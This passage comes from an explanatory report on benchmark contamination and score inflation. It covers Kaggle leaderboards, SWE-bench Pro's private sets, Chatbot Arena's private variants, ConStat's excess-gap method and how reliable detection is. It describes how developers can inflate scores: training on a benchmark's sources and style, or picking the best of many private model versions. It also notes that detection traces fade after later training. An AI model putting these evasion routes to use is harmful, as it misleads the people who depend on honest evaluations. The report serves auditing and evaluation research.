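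Roelofs and colleagues also looked at the top tenth of submissions, where overfitting should be worst. In the four accuracy competitions with the most submissions, one of which had 35,247, the public and private scores of this group differed by about 1 point at most. These differences were still larger than chance alone would usually produce, so some overfitting probably happened. With test sets of 200,000 examples or more, even a tiny difference is statistically significant. They suggest using at least 10,000 test examples.

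Blum and Hardt suggest that results like these can arise when contestants act on a score only if it is well above their previous best, which in effect applies the Ladder to their own submissions. Teams that chase small improvements do worse. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a physics competition in which the team leading the public leaderboard had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score, and finished eighth on the private leaderboard. The top ten were close together, so luck may account for some of the fall, but the team's public results had a sharp peak that its private results lacked.

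The Kaggle results indicate how much repeated checking of a public score inflates it, which helps in interpreting gaps on AI benchmarks. A developer whose model shows an 8-point gap on a large, randomly split test can't plausibly blame it on checking the public score too often. But Kaggle differs from AI benchmarks in two ways that call for caution. Contestants never see the public answers, whereas AI developers usually can, so the study provides no information about contamination. Kaggle also awards prizes on the private score, so contestants have less reason to overfit than AI developers, who get publicity from the public score.

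### A private leaderboard for coding

SWE-bench Pro tests whether a model can fix a bug or add a feature in a real software project, and hidden programs check its work. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, built it at Scale AI with 1,865 tasks in three sets. The public set has 731 tasks from 11 open-source projects. The commercial set has 276 tasks from 18 private projects that Scale AI obtained from start-ups. The held-out set has 858 tasks from 12 other open-source projects and mirrors the public set. The team chose open-source projects with restrictive licences, hoping companies would avoid training on them.

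Scale AI runs the models itself and publishes results on the public and commercial sets. Its results page, Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, gives the public scores and two early private scores. Morph (2026), a company that sells coding tools, copied the later private scores from Scale AI's leaderboard in September. Scores are percentages.

| Model | Public set | Commercial set | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
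| GPT-5 | 23.1 | 14.9 | 8.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7 | 17.8 | 4.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1 | 43.4 | 15.7 |
| Muse Spark | 55.0 | 44.7 | 10.3 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5 | 51.5 | 10.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9 | 47.1 | 4.8 |

Each of the last four gaps has a margin of error of 6 or 7 points, and the table leaves out many models for which a gap would be misleading. GPT-5, for example, has two public scores on Scale AI's page, 23.1% and 41.8%. The higher one probably comes from a run that allowed the model up to 250 steps per task instead of 50. Subtracting the private score from the higher figure would give a gap of 27 points, most of it due to the change in settings. The software around the model also affects scores. According to Morph, OpenAI reported 56.4% for GPT-5.2 Codex with its own software, whereas the model got 41.0% with Scale AI's on the same public questions. A tester who compares a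 developer's public figure with their own private one could therefore find a gap of 15 points without any contamination.

Even where the settings match, Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of company code rather than to inflation, and Scale AI's results page describes the private set as harder. The held-out set would make a better comparison because it has the same kind of source as the public one. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calls such a set, built by repeating the original collection procedure on unreleased tasks, a private mirror and says that it gives the strongest control over exposure. Scale AI kept the held-out set to check for overfitting, but says on its page that it will not publish the results on its public leaderboards.

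The public set has meanwhile lost much of its credibility. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* advised developers to move from that older, contaminated benchmark to SWE-bench Pro. Later that year, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the advice. The best public score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and an audit had found that about 30% of the public tasks were broken. Some tasks had checking programs that required details missing from the instructions, and others had programs that accepted incomplete work. Morph reports that Scale AI released a validated public set of 642 tasks in September.

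The two findings together are a little suspicious. The stricter of OpenAI's two counts is 200 broken tasks out of 731, or 27.4%. A model that scores 80.3% fails only 19.7% of the tasks, so at least 7.7% of all tasks must be broken ones that it passed. About 4% of all tasks are broken because their checks are too lenient. That leaves at least 26 or so tasks that the model passed even though the instructions were incomplete or misleading, or the checks were too strict. It may have guessed what the checks required from the rest of the project's code, which is a legitimate skill, or it may have seen the original fix in training.

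Outsiders also have to trust whoever runs a private leaderboard. Truong, Wang and colleagues warn in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that a company might favour its clients if it both runs private tests and sells services to developers. They recommend hiding the questions but publishing everything else, including what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does, and give the SAT, the American college admissions test, as an example. They add that questions are harder to keep secret when testing AI than when testing students, because the developer of a closed model can record them.

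### Questions dated after training

A question written after a model's training data ends can't be in that data, so nobody has to keep it secret. Truong and colleagues cite an early example from 2023, in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site, and none of ten recent ones. If the two groups had been equally hard for the model, a split this complete would occur by chance about once in 90,000 times. Memorization of the old problems is the obvious explanation, although some of the difference could come from the new problems being harder.

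*SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) applied the idea to software tasks, using a continually updated collection. The best result was 19.25% on the new tasks and 43.20%, under the same settings, on the older SWE-bench, which has the same kind of task. The authors suspected that coding agents were overfitted to the 12 projects from which SWE-bench took its tasks. Agents solved 22.96% of new tasks from those projects and 18.89% of new tasks from others, so familiarity with the projects seems to explain only about 4 points of the 24-point drop. The rest could come from memorization of particular old tasks or from the new tasks being harder, and the comparison has no reference model that would help tell which.

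Date-based tests also depend on knowing when the training data ends. Angulo and colleagues point out that for closed models, outsiders have only the developer's word for this date and can't check it. A developer accused of gaming could be wrong about the date or lie about it. Also, a problem published in March is new to a model whose training data ends in February but may be in the next model's training data, so two models tested on "new" questions may have been tested on different questions.

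### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena gets new questions continuously from its users. Two anonymous models answer each question, and the user votes for the better answer. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each AI model. The Arena looks hard to game because it has no fixed list of questions to memorize.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that some companies still had an unfair advantage. The Arena let a few developers privately test many unreleased versions of a model and publish only the one they chose. Between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta, before its Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google. The paper acknowledges that several of its authors work at Cohere, a competing developer whose models are on the leaderboard.

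To show that choosing the best score matters, the team entered two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 points. If a company entered 27 identical copies with errors of that size, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. Real versions differ in quality, so picking the best one raises a company's score by more than luck alone would, and part of the gain comes from having a model that Arena users like better. The paper's simulation is less helpful because it gives a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

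The inflation from luck would disappear if the Arena collected new votes for the chosen version and discarded the old ones. Singh and colleagues instead asked for a ban on withdrawing scores and a limit on private versions, for example three per developer at a time.

Singh and colleagues also object to unequal access to training data. Developers can record the requests that Arena users send to their models, and the team estimates that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. In the team's experiments, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test made from Arena requests, with little benefit on other tasks. Fresh questions can't reveal this kind of score inflation, because the models were trained on similar requests.

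### Five routes to an inflated score

The Arena result is an example of what Angulo and colleagues call distributional contamination, one of five routes by which a score can rise without an improvement in the ability the test is meant to measure. They sort the routes by whether the model gets the helpful information in training or during the test and, if in training, by what the information is about. A held-out test set blocks only the direct route.

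| Route | What reaches the model | Example | What could close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The question itself, in any wording | A public test copied into web data | Holding the questions out |
| Derivative | The source that the question came from | A hidden coding task taken from a public repository | Controlling the sources, or questions that combine several |
| Temporal | What happened after the events in the question | "Which gene causes this disease?", once a study has found the gene | Questions with no known answer when training ended |
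| Distributional | Many questions of the same pattern | New word problems built on a familiar template | Changing names and numbers, or generating new variants |
| Acquired | The answer, found during the test | A solution left in the test's files or posted online | Isolating the model and reading the record of its work |

A derivative leak could affect even SWE-bench Pro's held-out set. Scale AI hides which tasks it chose, but the repositories are public, and a model developer that ignores their licences can train on the code and its later fixes. In a temporal leak, the question may be new and require a prediction from old evidence, but the model's training data already includes the outcome. Unlike the others, an acquired leak depends on the particular test run, because the same model may find the answer when it has web access and not when it doesn't.

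Only direct contamination reliably widens the gap between public and hidden scores. The derivative, temporal and distributional routes usually raise both scores if the public and hidden questions have similar origins. A developer that wanted to game a test with a known hidden half would do better to train on the questions' sources and style than on the published questions. An acquired answer can affect either score, though a published answer is easier to find.

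Few developers report enough for a reader to tell which routes they have closed. Two people recruited by Angulo and colleagues examined 38 documents, including developers' reports on their models and papers about benchmarks. Only 5% of the documents fully described their controls on direct contamination, and none covered all five routes. The two people often disagreed about how to apply the scheme, and frequently about whether the acquired route was relevant to a test. The categories are useful for thinking about a test, but at present two people could use them to reach different conclusions about the same report.

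### Splitting by question or by source

When questions come in clusters, a random split can hide the effect of training on those clusters. If Scale AI had drawn its hidden tasks from the same 11 repositories as the public ones, a developer that had trained heavily on those repositories would have done better on both sets, and the gap between the scores would not have revealed that training. Using other repositories avoids this problem but makes the two sets less alike.

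The difference could be large. Scale AI says that no model passes 10% of the tasks in some repositories, while some models pass more than half in others. If a model's success rate varied between repositories with a standard deviation of 12 points, two sets drawn from 11 and 12 repositories would differ by up to about 10 points either way by chance, depending on which repositories went into each. Adding tasks from the same repositories would barely reduce this variation. An 8-point gap for one model would therefore be weak evidence of test gaming, even though nobody had rewritten a question.

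Comparing models removes much of this luck because they all face the same repositories. GPT-5.4 scored 15.7 points lower on Scale AI's commercial set than on its public set, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 4.8 points lower, a difference of 10.9 points. The margin of error on that difference would be about 10 points if the errors were independent, and it is probably smaller because both models attempted the same tasks. But these are the largest and smallest of the four recent gaps, so some of the difference is likely to be chance.

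If the contrast is real, it may reflect GPT-5.4's exposure to the public tasks. But the public tasks come from open-source projects and the commercial ones from private company code. A model trained mostly on open-source code could lose more on company code than a rival whose developer bought commercial code for training, even if neither had seen any of the test questions.

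## Telling inflation from difficulty: the statistics, and models contaminated on purpose

Before attributing a gap to inflation, a tester has to account for chance, using a statistical formula and enough questions, and for differences in difficulty, usually by comparing against a set of reference models. Several teams have checked how well this works by deliberately training models on test questions and measuring how much of the resulting inflation a method detects.

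### How much of a gap can be luck

A test score estimates the share of all such questions that a model would get right. If that share is *p* and the test has *n* questions, chance typically moves the score by √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which statisticians call the standard error. When a model takes two separate tests, the squares of the two errors add up, so

SE(gap) = √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂)

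Suppose a model gets 95% on the public test and 90% on the fresh one. With 1,000 questions on each, the standard error of the gap is √(0.0475/1,000 + 0.09/1,000), or about 1.2 points. A 5-point gap is more than four times that, which almost never happens by chance. With 100 questions on each, the standard error is about 3.7 points, and a model that was equally good at both tests would show a gap of 5 points or more, in either direction, about 18% of the time.

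The formula also gives the number of questions a tester needs to write. The usual convention is to accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and aim for an 80% chance of catching a real effect, which requires a gap of 2.8 standard errors. Distinguishing 95% from 90% then takes about 430 questions on each test, and distinguishing 95% from 93% takes about 2,200. Some well-known tests are much smaller. HumanEval has 164 questions, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives a standard error of about 4 points on a single score for a test of that size if the model gets half the questions right.

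Most models answer with some randomness, and the same paper found that this usually adds more noise than the choice of questions does. Asking each question several times and averaging the answers therefore helps a lot. But if a model nearly always answers a given question the same way, a tester who asks 100 questions ten times each and treats the 1,000 answers as separate results will get a standard error about three times too small. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for these calculations, notes that correct standard errors can be more than three times the ones usually reported. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a researcher named Messing found that the standard errors typically reported are 40 to 60% too small. If so, a 5-point gap with a reported standard error of 2 points is between 1 and 1.5 standard errors,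 rather than the apparent 2.5.

Testers can reduce the noise by making each fresh question a rewrite of one public question and taking the difference in score within each pair, which cancels out the difficulty the two share. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) also recommends taking paired differences when comparing two models on one set of questions. *CleanScore* paired 200 GSM8K problems with rewrites and got a margin of error of 3.5 points on the gap for Phi-3-mini, about half of what two unrelated sets of 200 problems would give. Pairing isn't possible with GSM1k because its problems aren't rewrites of particular GSM8K problems.

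A tester who examines 40 clean models and flags every gap that is significant at the 5% level will flag about two of them by chance. The threshold therefore has to become stricter as the number of models grows.

### Predicting the public score from the fresh one

More questions reduce the noise but do nothing about a difference in difficulty. Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, presented a method that estimates this difference from the scores of reference models:

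1. Choose about 20 models from reputable developers, add a dummy that guesses at random, and score all of them on both tests.
2. Sort the public scores from lowest to highest, do the same with the fresh scores, and pair them by rank. The fifth-lowest fresh score goes with the fifth-lowest public score, even if they belong to different models.
3. Draw a smooth curve through the pairs. The curve, *H*, converts a score on the fresh test into the public score that one would expect of an ordinary model.
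4. Score the suspect model on both tests, read its expected public score off the curve, and subtract this from its actual public score.

What remains is the excess gap:

excess gap = (public − fresh) − (*H*(fresh) − fresh) = public − *H*(fresh)

The program then repeats the calculation many times, each time drawing a new random sample of the reference models and the questions, with repeats allowed. This procedure, called a bootstrap, indicates how much the result depends on which models and questions happened to be included. It yields a p-value, the probability of an excess at least this large if the model had no inflation. (The probability that the model is inflated is a different number, which also depends on how common inflation is.)

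In the paper's illustration, a model gets 60% on the fresh test. The curve predicts 37% on the public test, but the model gets 72%, so the excess gap is 35 points, with a p-value of 0.01%. The raw gap is only 12 points because the public test was much harder than the fresh one, which hid about two thirds of the inflation. With the reworded HellaSwag questions, difficulty had the opposite effect and created a gap in uncontaminated models.

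Dekoninck and colleagues ran simulations to see what happens without some of these steps. In each scenario they tested a clean model 1,000 times. A sound method should then give p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a method that gives too many small ones will accuse clean models. Comparing the two raw scores failed when the public questions were even slightly easier. Rescaling the scores by the reference models' average and spread failed when the tests were not linearly related. Pairing each model's two scores without sorting failed when the reference scores were noisy, probably because noise flattens the fitted curve, which then predicts too low a public score for strong models. Including the dummy that guesses at random mattered when there were only five reference models, because without it the curve followed the quirks of a few similar scores.

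A single reference model is a poor substitute for the ConStat curve. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* reanalysed the answers that Dekoninck and colleagues released. It corrected each model's gap between original and reworded questions by subtracting the gap of one clean model, a base version of Llama 2. The largest corrected gap was 16.4 points, for Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on GSM8K. For the same model, test and kind of question, the ConStat curve gives an excess of only 2.8 points, with a p-value of 7%. The corrected gap is probably larger because Llama 2 is much weaker. The score of a model that fails most of the original problems cannot fall far when the wording gets harder, so its gap is too small a correction for a model that solves 82% of them.

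Reference models can also measure the difficulty of individual questions. Braun proposes this for a different kind of check, which sorts a benchmark's questions by how familiar they seem to the model and compares its accuracy on the most and least familiar quarters. Easy questions are probably more common online, so they would seem more familiar and the model would answer more of them correctly even if it had memorized nothing. Braun therefore proposes recording what share of the reference models solves each question and comparing only groups with the same mix of difficulty. Braun also warns against measuring accuracy on the same questions used to fit the familiarity score, because this makes a clean model's accuracy look inflated.

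### Three grades of inflation

Dekoninck and colleagues use "contamination" for any score higher than the model's performance elsewhere would justify, whatever the cause. By this definition, a developer who merely keeps the version with the best benchmark score has a contaminated model. A positive ConStat result is therefore evidence of score inflation, but it does not establish that the test questions were in the training data.

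They sort inflated scores into three grades by how well the scores carry over to other questions. In the most severe grade, the score drops when the questions are reworded, which suggests that the model has memorized the exact text. In the middle grade, the score holds when the questions are reworded but drops on new questions of the same kind. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the alternative questions for both comparisons. In the mildest grade, the score carries over to new questions of the same kind but not to a different benchmark of the same skill, such as MathQA in place of GSM8K.

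The mildest grade is the hardest to interpret. Phi-2 had an excess of 36 points on GSM8K relative to MathQA, but the team doubted that anything improper had caused it. On GSM8K a model can reason in writing before it answers, whereas MathQA is multiple-choice and the model had to answer at once. Small models trained to reason step by step do well in the first format and badly in the second.

Several well-known models received the middle grade. Mistral 7B had an excess of 8.3 points on GSM8K, and Yi-34B had 5.0 points on ARC, a test of school science, and 6.5 on HellaSwag. The top three 7-billion-parameter models on a public leaderboard each had an excess of a little over 7 points on GSM8K. Dekoninck and colleagues suggest that selection could explain this last result, because the leaderboard lists thousands of models and people often build new ones by merging old ones and keeping whichever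 mixture scores best. That would inflate the scores without anyone training on the test.

### When the reference models are contaminated too

A reference model that has trained on the public test pulls the curve up. The curve then predicts public scores that are too high for other models, which shrinks their excess gaps. If every reference model had 8 points of inflation, a suspect model with 8 points would show no excess gap, and one with 20 would show a gap of about 12. Contaminated reference models therefore make false accusations less likely, but the method will miss any inflation that the whole industry shares.

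To check for this, Dekoninck and colleagues tested each reference model against the others, correcting for the number of tests. No model had inflated scores on reworded questions. On new questions, Mistral 7B had inflated scores on two of the four benchmarks, and Llama 3 70B and Llama 2 70B on one each. Meta had already reported the Llama 2 70B case. The team dropped Mistral 7B but kept the two Llama models, accepting some loss of sensitivity to avoid more false alarms.

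Contamination of the fresh test has the opposite effect. If the reference models have trained on its questions, their fresh scores are too high, which lowers the curve and makes a clean suspect model seem to have an excess gap. This matters for any rebuilt test that has since become public, as GSM1k seems to have. A tester using GSM1k today would have to choose reference models from before its release.

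Clean reference models are scarce. The reanalysis of ConStat's data first looked for models whose training data ended before a benchmark came out. In a set of 12 models and 11 benchmarks, 9 of the benchmarks had no such model. A larger set of 69 models contained a few, but they were old and weak, and estimates based on them were unstable. On GSM8K, two ways of averaging the same data gave estimates with opposite signs.

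Some recent models may still be usable. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, which found that ERNIE could reproduce HumanEval questions, ran the same check on three other base models. Marking the reproduced questions as wrong lowered the average score by 1.5 points for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base and 1.3 for Hy3-preview-Base, compared with 16.6 for ERNIE. These two strong models' scores therefore seem to depend little on verbatim leaks. But the check detects only text that a model can reproduce, so a model trained on reworded questions could pass it.

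*CleanScore* replaces the reference models with 60 arithmetic problems and 40 science questions, all written privately, along with two rewrites of each. No model could have trained on these, so a model's gap between the first versions and the rewrites estimates how much rewriting alone changes its score. The audit subtracts this from the gap on the public benchmark and adds a tolerance of 2 points in case the private questions behave differently.

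This approach strictly limits false alarms, but it misses much of the real inflation. In simulations with 200 public questions, the raw gap revealed a planted 10-point inflation at least 96% of the time. Once the audit allowed for difficulty, it detected the inflation in 5% of cases on arithmetic and 11% on science, mostly because such small sets of private questions give a noisy estimate. With 800 public and 200 private questions, detection rose to 58% on arithmetic and 87% on science. Most of the effort in a reliable audit thus goes into measuring difficulty rather than the gap.

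### Recovering inflation that researchers planted

Dekoninck and colleagues tested ConStat on models whose scores they had inflated themselves. They trained 70 copies of two small models, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, each on half of one benchmark, and varied the number of passes, the learning rate and the wording. They excluded nine runs that ended during a spike in training error, leaving 61. They measured true inflation as a model's score on the half it had trained on minus its score on the other half.

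With reworded questions, ConStat detected 89% of the 46 models that had trained on the original text. With new questions, it detected 98% of all 61 models. The best rival methods, which look for signs of memorized text, detected 85% and 71%, respectively. The comparison favoured those rivals, because the team set their detection thresholds using questions known to be clean, which an outside auditor wouldn't have. The one rival that didn't need clean questions detected 22% and 16%. All 61 models were contaminated, so the experiment doesn't measure how often ConStat wrongly flags a clean model. The paper's evidence on that comes from simulations.

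The estimated inflation also matched the true figure closely, with a squared correlation of 0.94. The table shows some of the models trained on GSM8K, with scores in per cent and the other figures in percentage points.

| Model and what it trained on | Score on the leaked half | True inflation | Excess gap against reworded questions | Excess gap against new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original text, five passes | 92.1 | 79.4 | 40.4 | 82.8 |
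| Llama 2, reworded text, five passes | 64.6 | 50.4 | −6.8 | 55.7 |
| Llama 2, original text, one pass | 25.2 | 7.9 | 5.4 | 11.9 |
| Phi-2, original text, five passes | 79.5 | 36.0 | 15.0 | 41.5 |
| Phi-2, original text, low learning rate | 60.1 | 6.5 | 0.6 | 2.3 |

The last row shows the only GSM8K model that ConStat missed with new questions. In the other 17 cases the excess gap was higher than the true inflation, and over all 18 it was about 3.6 points too high on average. One possible reason is that the "true" figure is too low. If training on half of a benchmark also improves a model's score on the other half, the difference between the halves understates how much the training raised the score.

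The column for reworded questions is much less accurate. It shows about half of the inflation in the models that memorized the original text, and none in the model that trained on a reworded version. In the reanalysis of the same data, the gap between scores on original and reworded questions likewise identified at least 62% of the models in each group that had trained on the original text, but none of those that had trained on the reworded text. Comparing scores on reworded and new questions did identify that last group, with an average difference of 33 points.

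*CleanScore* measured how much of the effect of contamination an audit misses when it compares scores on original problems with scores on rewrites. It trained four models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on 100 of the 200 GSM8K problems in its audit, four times each, and used the other 100 problems as a baseline. Training raised accuracy on the leaked wording by 25 points more than on the untouched problems. It also raised accuracy by 19 points on rewrites that the models had never seen, so comparing originals with rewrites would show a gap of only 6 points. That comparison would miss about 76% of the effect, though the margin of error runs from 50% to over 100%. One of the models, StableLM, gained more on the rewrites (21 points) than on the leaked wording (18 points), which reversed the expected gap.

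With multiple-choice questions, comparing scores on original and rewritten versions can completely fail to detect contamination. The rewrites of ARC changed the question but kept the same four options. When StableLM was trained on the original questions followed by the correct option, its accuracy rose by 49 points on the originals and 51 on the rewrites. Rewording the options as well reduced the gain to 24 points, so much of it still carried over. In an earlier attempt, the leaked text ended with a letter, such as "Answer: A.", while the scoring program used the probability the model assigned to the text of each option. The model learned to favour whichever option came first, and its accuracy on the leaked questions fell by 18 points. A leak can therefore lower a score if it teaches the model a format that doesn't match the scoring method.

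### Inflation that carries over to new questions

New questions of the same kind reveal more inflation than rewrites do, but they can miss it too. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, studied soft contamination, which is training on examples that pose the same underlying problem as a test question in quite different words. They split three benchmarks in half, trained Olmo 3 7B on such copies of one half, and tested it on both halves. MuSR requires reasoning about long stories, ZebraLogic consists of logic puzzles, and MBPP asks for short Python programs. The table gives accuracy in per cent and gaps in points.

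| Benchmark | Trained on | Before training | Seen half | Unseen half | Gap between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | exact copies | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 0.6 |
| MuSR | close copies | 66.0 | 85.8 | 86.2 | −0.4 |
| ZebraLogic | exact copies | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 5.0 |
| ZebraLogic | paraphrases | 36.9 | 39.2 | 36.2 | 3.0 |
| MBPP | exact copies | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 14.2 |
| MBPP | close copies | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 1.5 |

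On MuSR, the model's score rose by more than 20 points on questions it had never seen. A tester who published half the questions and hid the rest would have found no gap, even though that is the best design for ruling out a difference in difficulty. A fresh parallel test would probably have shown no gap either, if its writers had imitated the originals well.

Whether this rise is inflation or learning depends on how far it extends to other tests, so Spiesberger and colleagues checked a related benchmark in each case. Training on MuSR did not raise the score on TrueDetective, another mystery-solving test, which suggests that the model had learned MuSR's format and not a general skill. But Olmo 3 scores only 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing would score 24%, and a test that is far too hard can't show a modest improvement. Training on the close copies of MBPP questions also raised the score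 on HumanEval, from 55.3% to 67.0%, so at least part of the MBPP gain looks like real learning. ZebraLogic is a poor guide because many of its supposedly unseen puzzles were not new to the model. About half of its test questions were already in Olmo 3's training data.

Those experiments used heavy contamination. In another, the team estimated that ordinary training data contains about 4 close copies of each test question per 10,000 examples. They then mixed copies of half of MuSR into ordinary training examples at that rate and trained three models on the mixture. After ten passes, the models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half than models trained without the copies. For one of them, part of the difference came from the comparison model getting worse.

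This can happen without bad faith. The team searched Olmo 3's training data, which its developers publish, and found at least one close copy of every MBPP problem and of 76% of the CodeForces problems they checked, even though the developers had filtered the data. When the team applied the filters that several leading developers describe, no single method removed more than 6.5% of the copies.

Dekoninck and colleagues argue that a performance-based test is hard to evade because a cheating developer would have to make improvements that carry over to new questions. This holds if the improvements must carry over to the skill itself, but Spiesberger's results suggest that carrying over to questions of the same pattern is enough. Comparing scores with those on a different benchmark could expose a model improved only in this way, but the Phi-2 result shows that such a comparison also picks up innocent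 differences in format. Comparison tests that differ more from the original can reveal more inflation, but their results are harder to interpret.

### Looking for traces of memorized text

The studies so far in this section compare scores. Researchers can also look for traces that training text leaves in a model, as Zhang's team did with GSM8K. Such traces would be valuable in a dispute because they bear directly on whether the test was in the training data. Three recent studies have examined how dependable they are.

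Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three leading methods on 25 models, in cases where they knew or could reasonably infer what the training data contained. The methods were right in 201 of 335 attempts. One compares the suspect questions with a set the model has certainly not seen, and it raised false alarms when the two sets differed in kind, which is another form of the difficulty mismatch problem. Another generates its own comparison text, but a benchmark contained too little text to train it to do this convincingly. The third gave similar results for the part of a dataset that a model had trained on and the part it hadn't. The team concluded that no statistical method can yet replace disclosure of the training data.

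Deliberate contamination is even harder to trace in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, trained models on test questions with worked solutions and then applied ten detection methods. Several methods worked at first. They worked much less well after a short further stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for right answers, although most of the score inflation remained. When the team contaminated finished reasoning models as the last step of training, most of the methods did little better than guessing. The models had also become more confident about similar unseen questions, so there was little difference left to detect. This fits what Spiesberger's team found in scores, that a model can learn from leaked questions without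 memorizing them.

An audit that finds nothing may therefore have examined a clean model, or it may have been too weak to find anything. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, worked out how to tell these apart. Suppose the model has seen a share *α* of the test's questions, and that seen and unseen questions differ by *e* standard deviations on whatever trace the auditor measures. The strength of the evidence from *m* questions is then *α* × *e* × √*m*. For an 80% chance of detection, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the auditor needs roughly

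*m* ≈ (2.49 / (*α* × *e*))²

Halving either the share of leaked questions or the strength of the trace, *e*, quadruples the number of questions the auditor needs. The team measured *e* by training a small model on test questions in several forms. It was about 1.0 for exact copies, 0.7 for paraphrases and 0.44 for text with the words shuffled. If the model has seen a tenth of the test, the formula gives about 610, 1,260 and 3,190 questions, respectively. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, which would be enough for exact copies, barely enough for paraphrases and far too few for shuffled text. When the model had seen only the answers, the trace was indistinguishable from zero, and no number of questions would have helped.

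Even these numbers are too low. In nine trials, audits of the size the formula recommends succeeded between 1% and 74% of the time instead of the intended 80%, and they typically needed about 1.7 times as many questions. Simulating the actual test on sample data gave better plans. The team also devised a way to certify a minimum value for *α*, but with 512 questions it never certified anything above zero. Certifying a leak of 10 or 20% would take between 3,500 and 79,000 questions.

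All of this requires some examples that the model has certainly seen and others that it certainly hasn't, because *e* is the difference between them. An outsider auditing a closed model usually has neither. Shihab and colleagues conclude that, without these examples, an auditor can't determine the strength of the trace or the share of leaked questions unless they make further assumptions, so a result of "no evidence" can't be interpreted. Their experiments used small, old models and none from a leading developer. This makes the exact numbers uncertain but doesn't weaken the argument.

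### When an excess gap measures inflation

Score gaps have an advantage over traces here because a tester can use them without knowing what the suspect model was trained on. The tester still needs an estimate of what the suspect would have scored without inflation, and the reference models give a good one only under certain conditions.

The reference models should not have trained on either test, and they should work in a similar way to the suspected model. A curve built from models that answer immediately is a bad guide to a model that reasons at length, because different questions may be hard for each kind. Some reference models should also be about as strong as the suspected model, because the curve is only an extrapolation beyond the strongest of them. New leading models usually require this extrapolation, since most models old enough not to have trained on either test are much weaker.

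The comparison questions should be new and made by the original recipe, and they should stay private until every model, including the reference models, has answered them. Rewrites take less work to produce and can be paired with the originals, but they miss most of what a contaminated model has learned. All answers must also be scored the same way. *CleanScore* at first cut off answers at 320 tokens (pieces of words), which truncated about 30% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers, and the model scored 71% on GSM8K. Raising the limit brought its score to 93% but barely changed the gap. But on the private science questions, which no model could have seen, changing how the program read the answers produced a gap of 8.8 points for two of the five models.

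Mistakes in these conditions can make the excess gap too small or too large. It is too small if the reference models are inflated or if inflation carries over to new questions. It is too large if the reference models have seen the fresh questions. Unsuitable reference models or scoring can cause either error. If a tester has ruled out the causes that make it too large, the excess gap is best read as a minimum estimate of the inflation. A small excess gap is weaker evidence, and means little unless the tester also states the smallest inflation that the test could have detected.

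Scores near 100% make inflation hard to measure even if everything else is right. The only three models whose inflation ConStat clearly overestimated had perfect scores on the leaked questions, which capped their true inflation. More often the gap becomes too small to detect, as may have happened with Mistral Large. The table below uses the formula from that case, gap = *m*(1 − *s*), to show the gaps for a model that has memorized 20% of the public test. The last column gives the number of questions needed on each test for an 80% chance of detecting them.

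| Score on the fresh test | Score on the public test | Gap in points | Questions needed on each test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 10 | 380 |
| 80% | 84% | 4 | 1,440 |
| 90% | 92% | 2 | 3,200 |
| 95% | 96% | 1 | 6,700 |
| 99% | 99.2% | 0.2 | 35,000 |

These figures account only for chance, and any uncertainty about difficulty increases them. A similar problem occurs near zero, where models fail almost everything. One of ConStat's smallest p-values was for a Qwen model that scored 6.5% on GSM8K, with an excess gap of 5.4 points. Larger models in the same family showed much less evidence of inflation on new GSM8K questions.

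To test strong models without paying for a harder test, a tester can keep only the questions from each test that most reference models get wrong. A model that gets 95% overall might get 60% of those. If it has memorized 20% of the public ones, the gap would be 8 points, which about 560 questions from each test could detect. The tester has to choose the questions by the reference models' mistakes rather than the suspect model's, because the suspect model will have missed some questions by bad luck, and its score on those would rise on a second attempt whether or not it had seen them before.

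## Gaps on safety tests

Yu and colleagues count TruthfulQA among safety benchmarks, so the gaps of up to 16 points between it and the rebuilt set, Retro-Misconceptions, are in a broad sense gaps on a safety test. But TruthfulQA only tests whether answers are true, and nobody seems to have rebuilt a refusal test with the same care. Researchers have instead compared well-known lists of harmful requests with new ones meant to be harder or different. Some of the gaps they found are very large, but the causes are hard to establish. The clearest evidence comes from a developer, Anthropic, which trained a model on cases like those in its own test and then checked what else had changed.

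### A public list and its harder replacement

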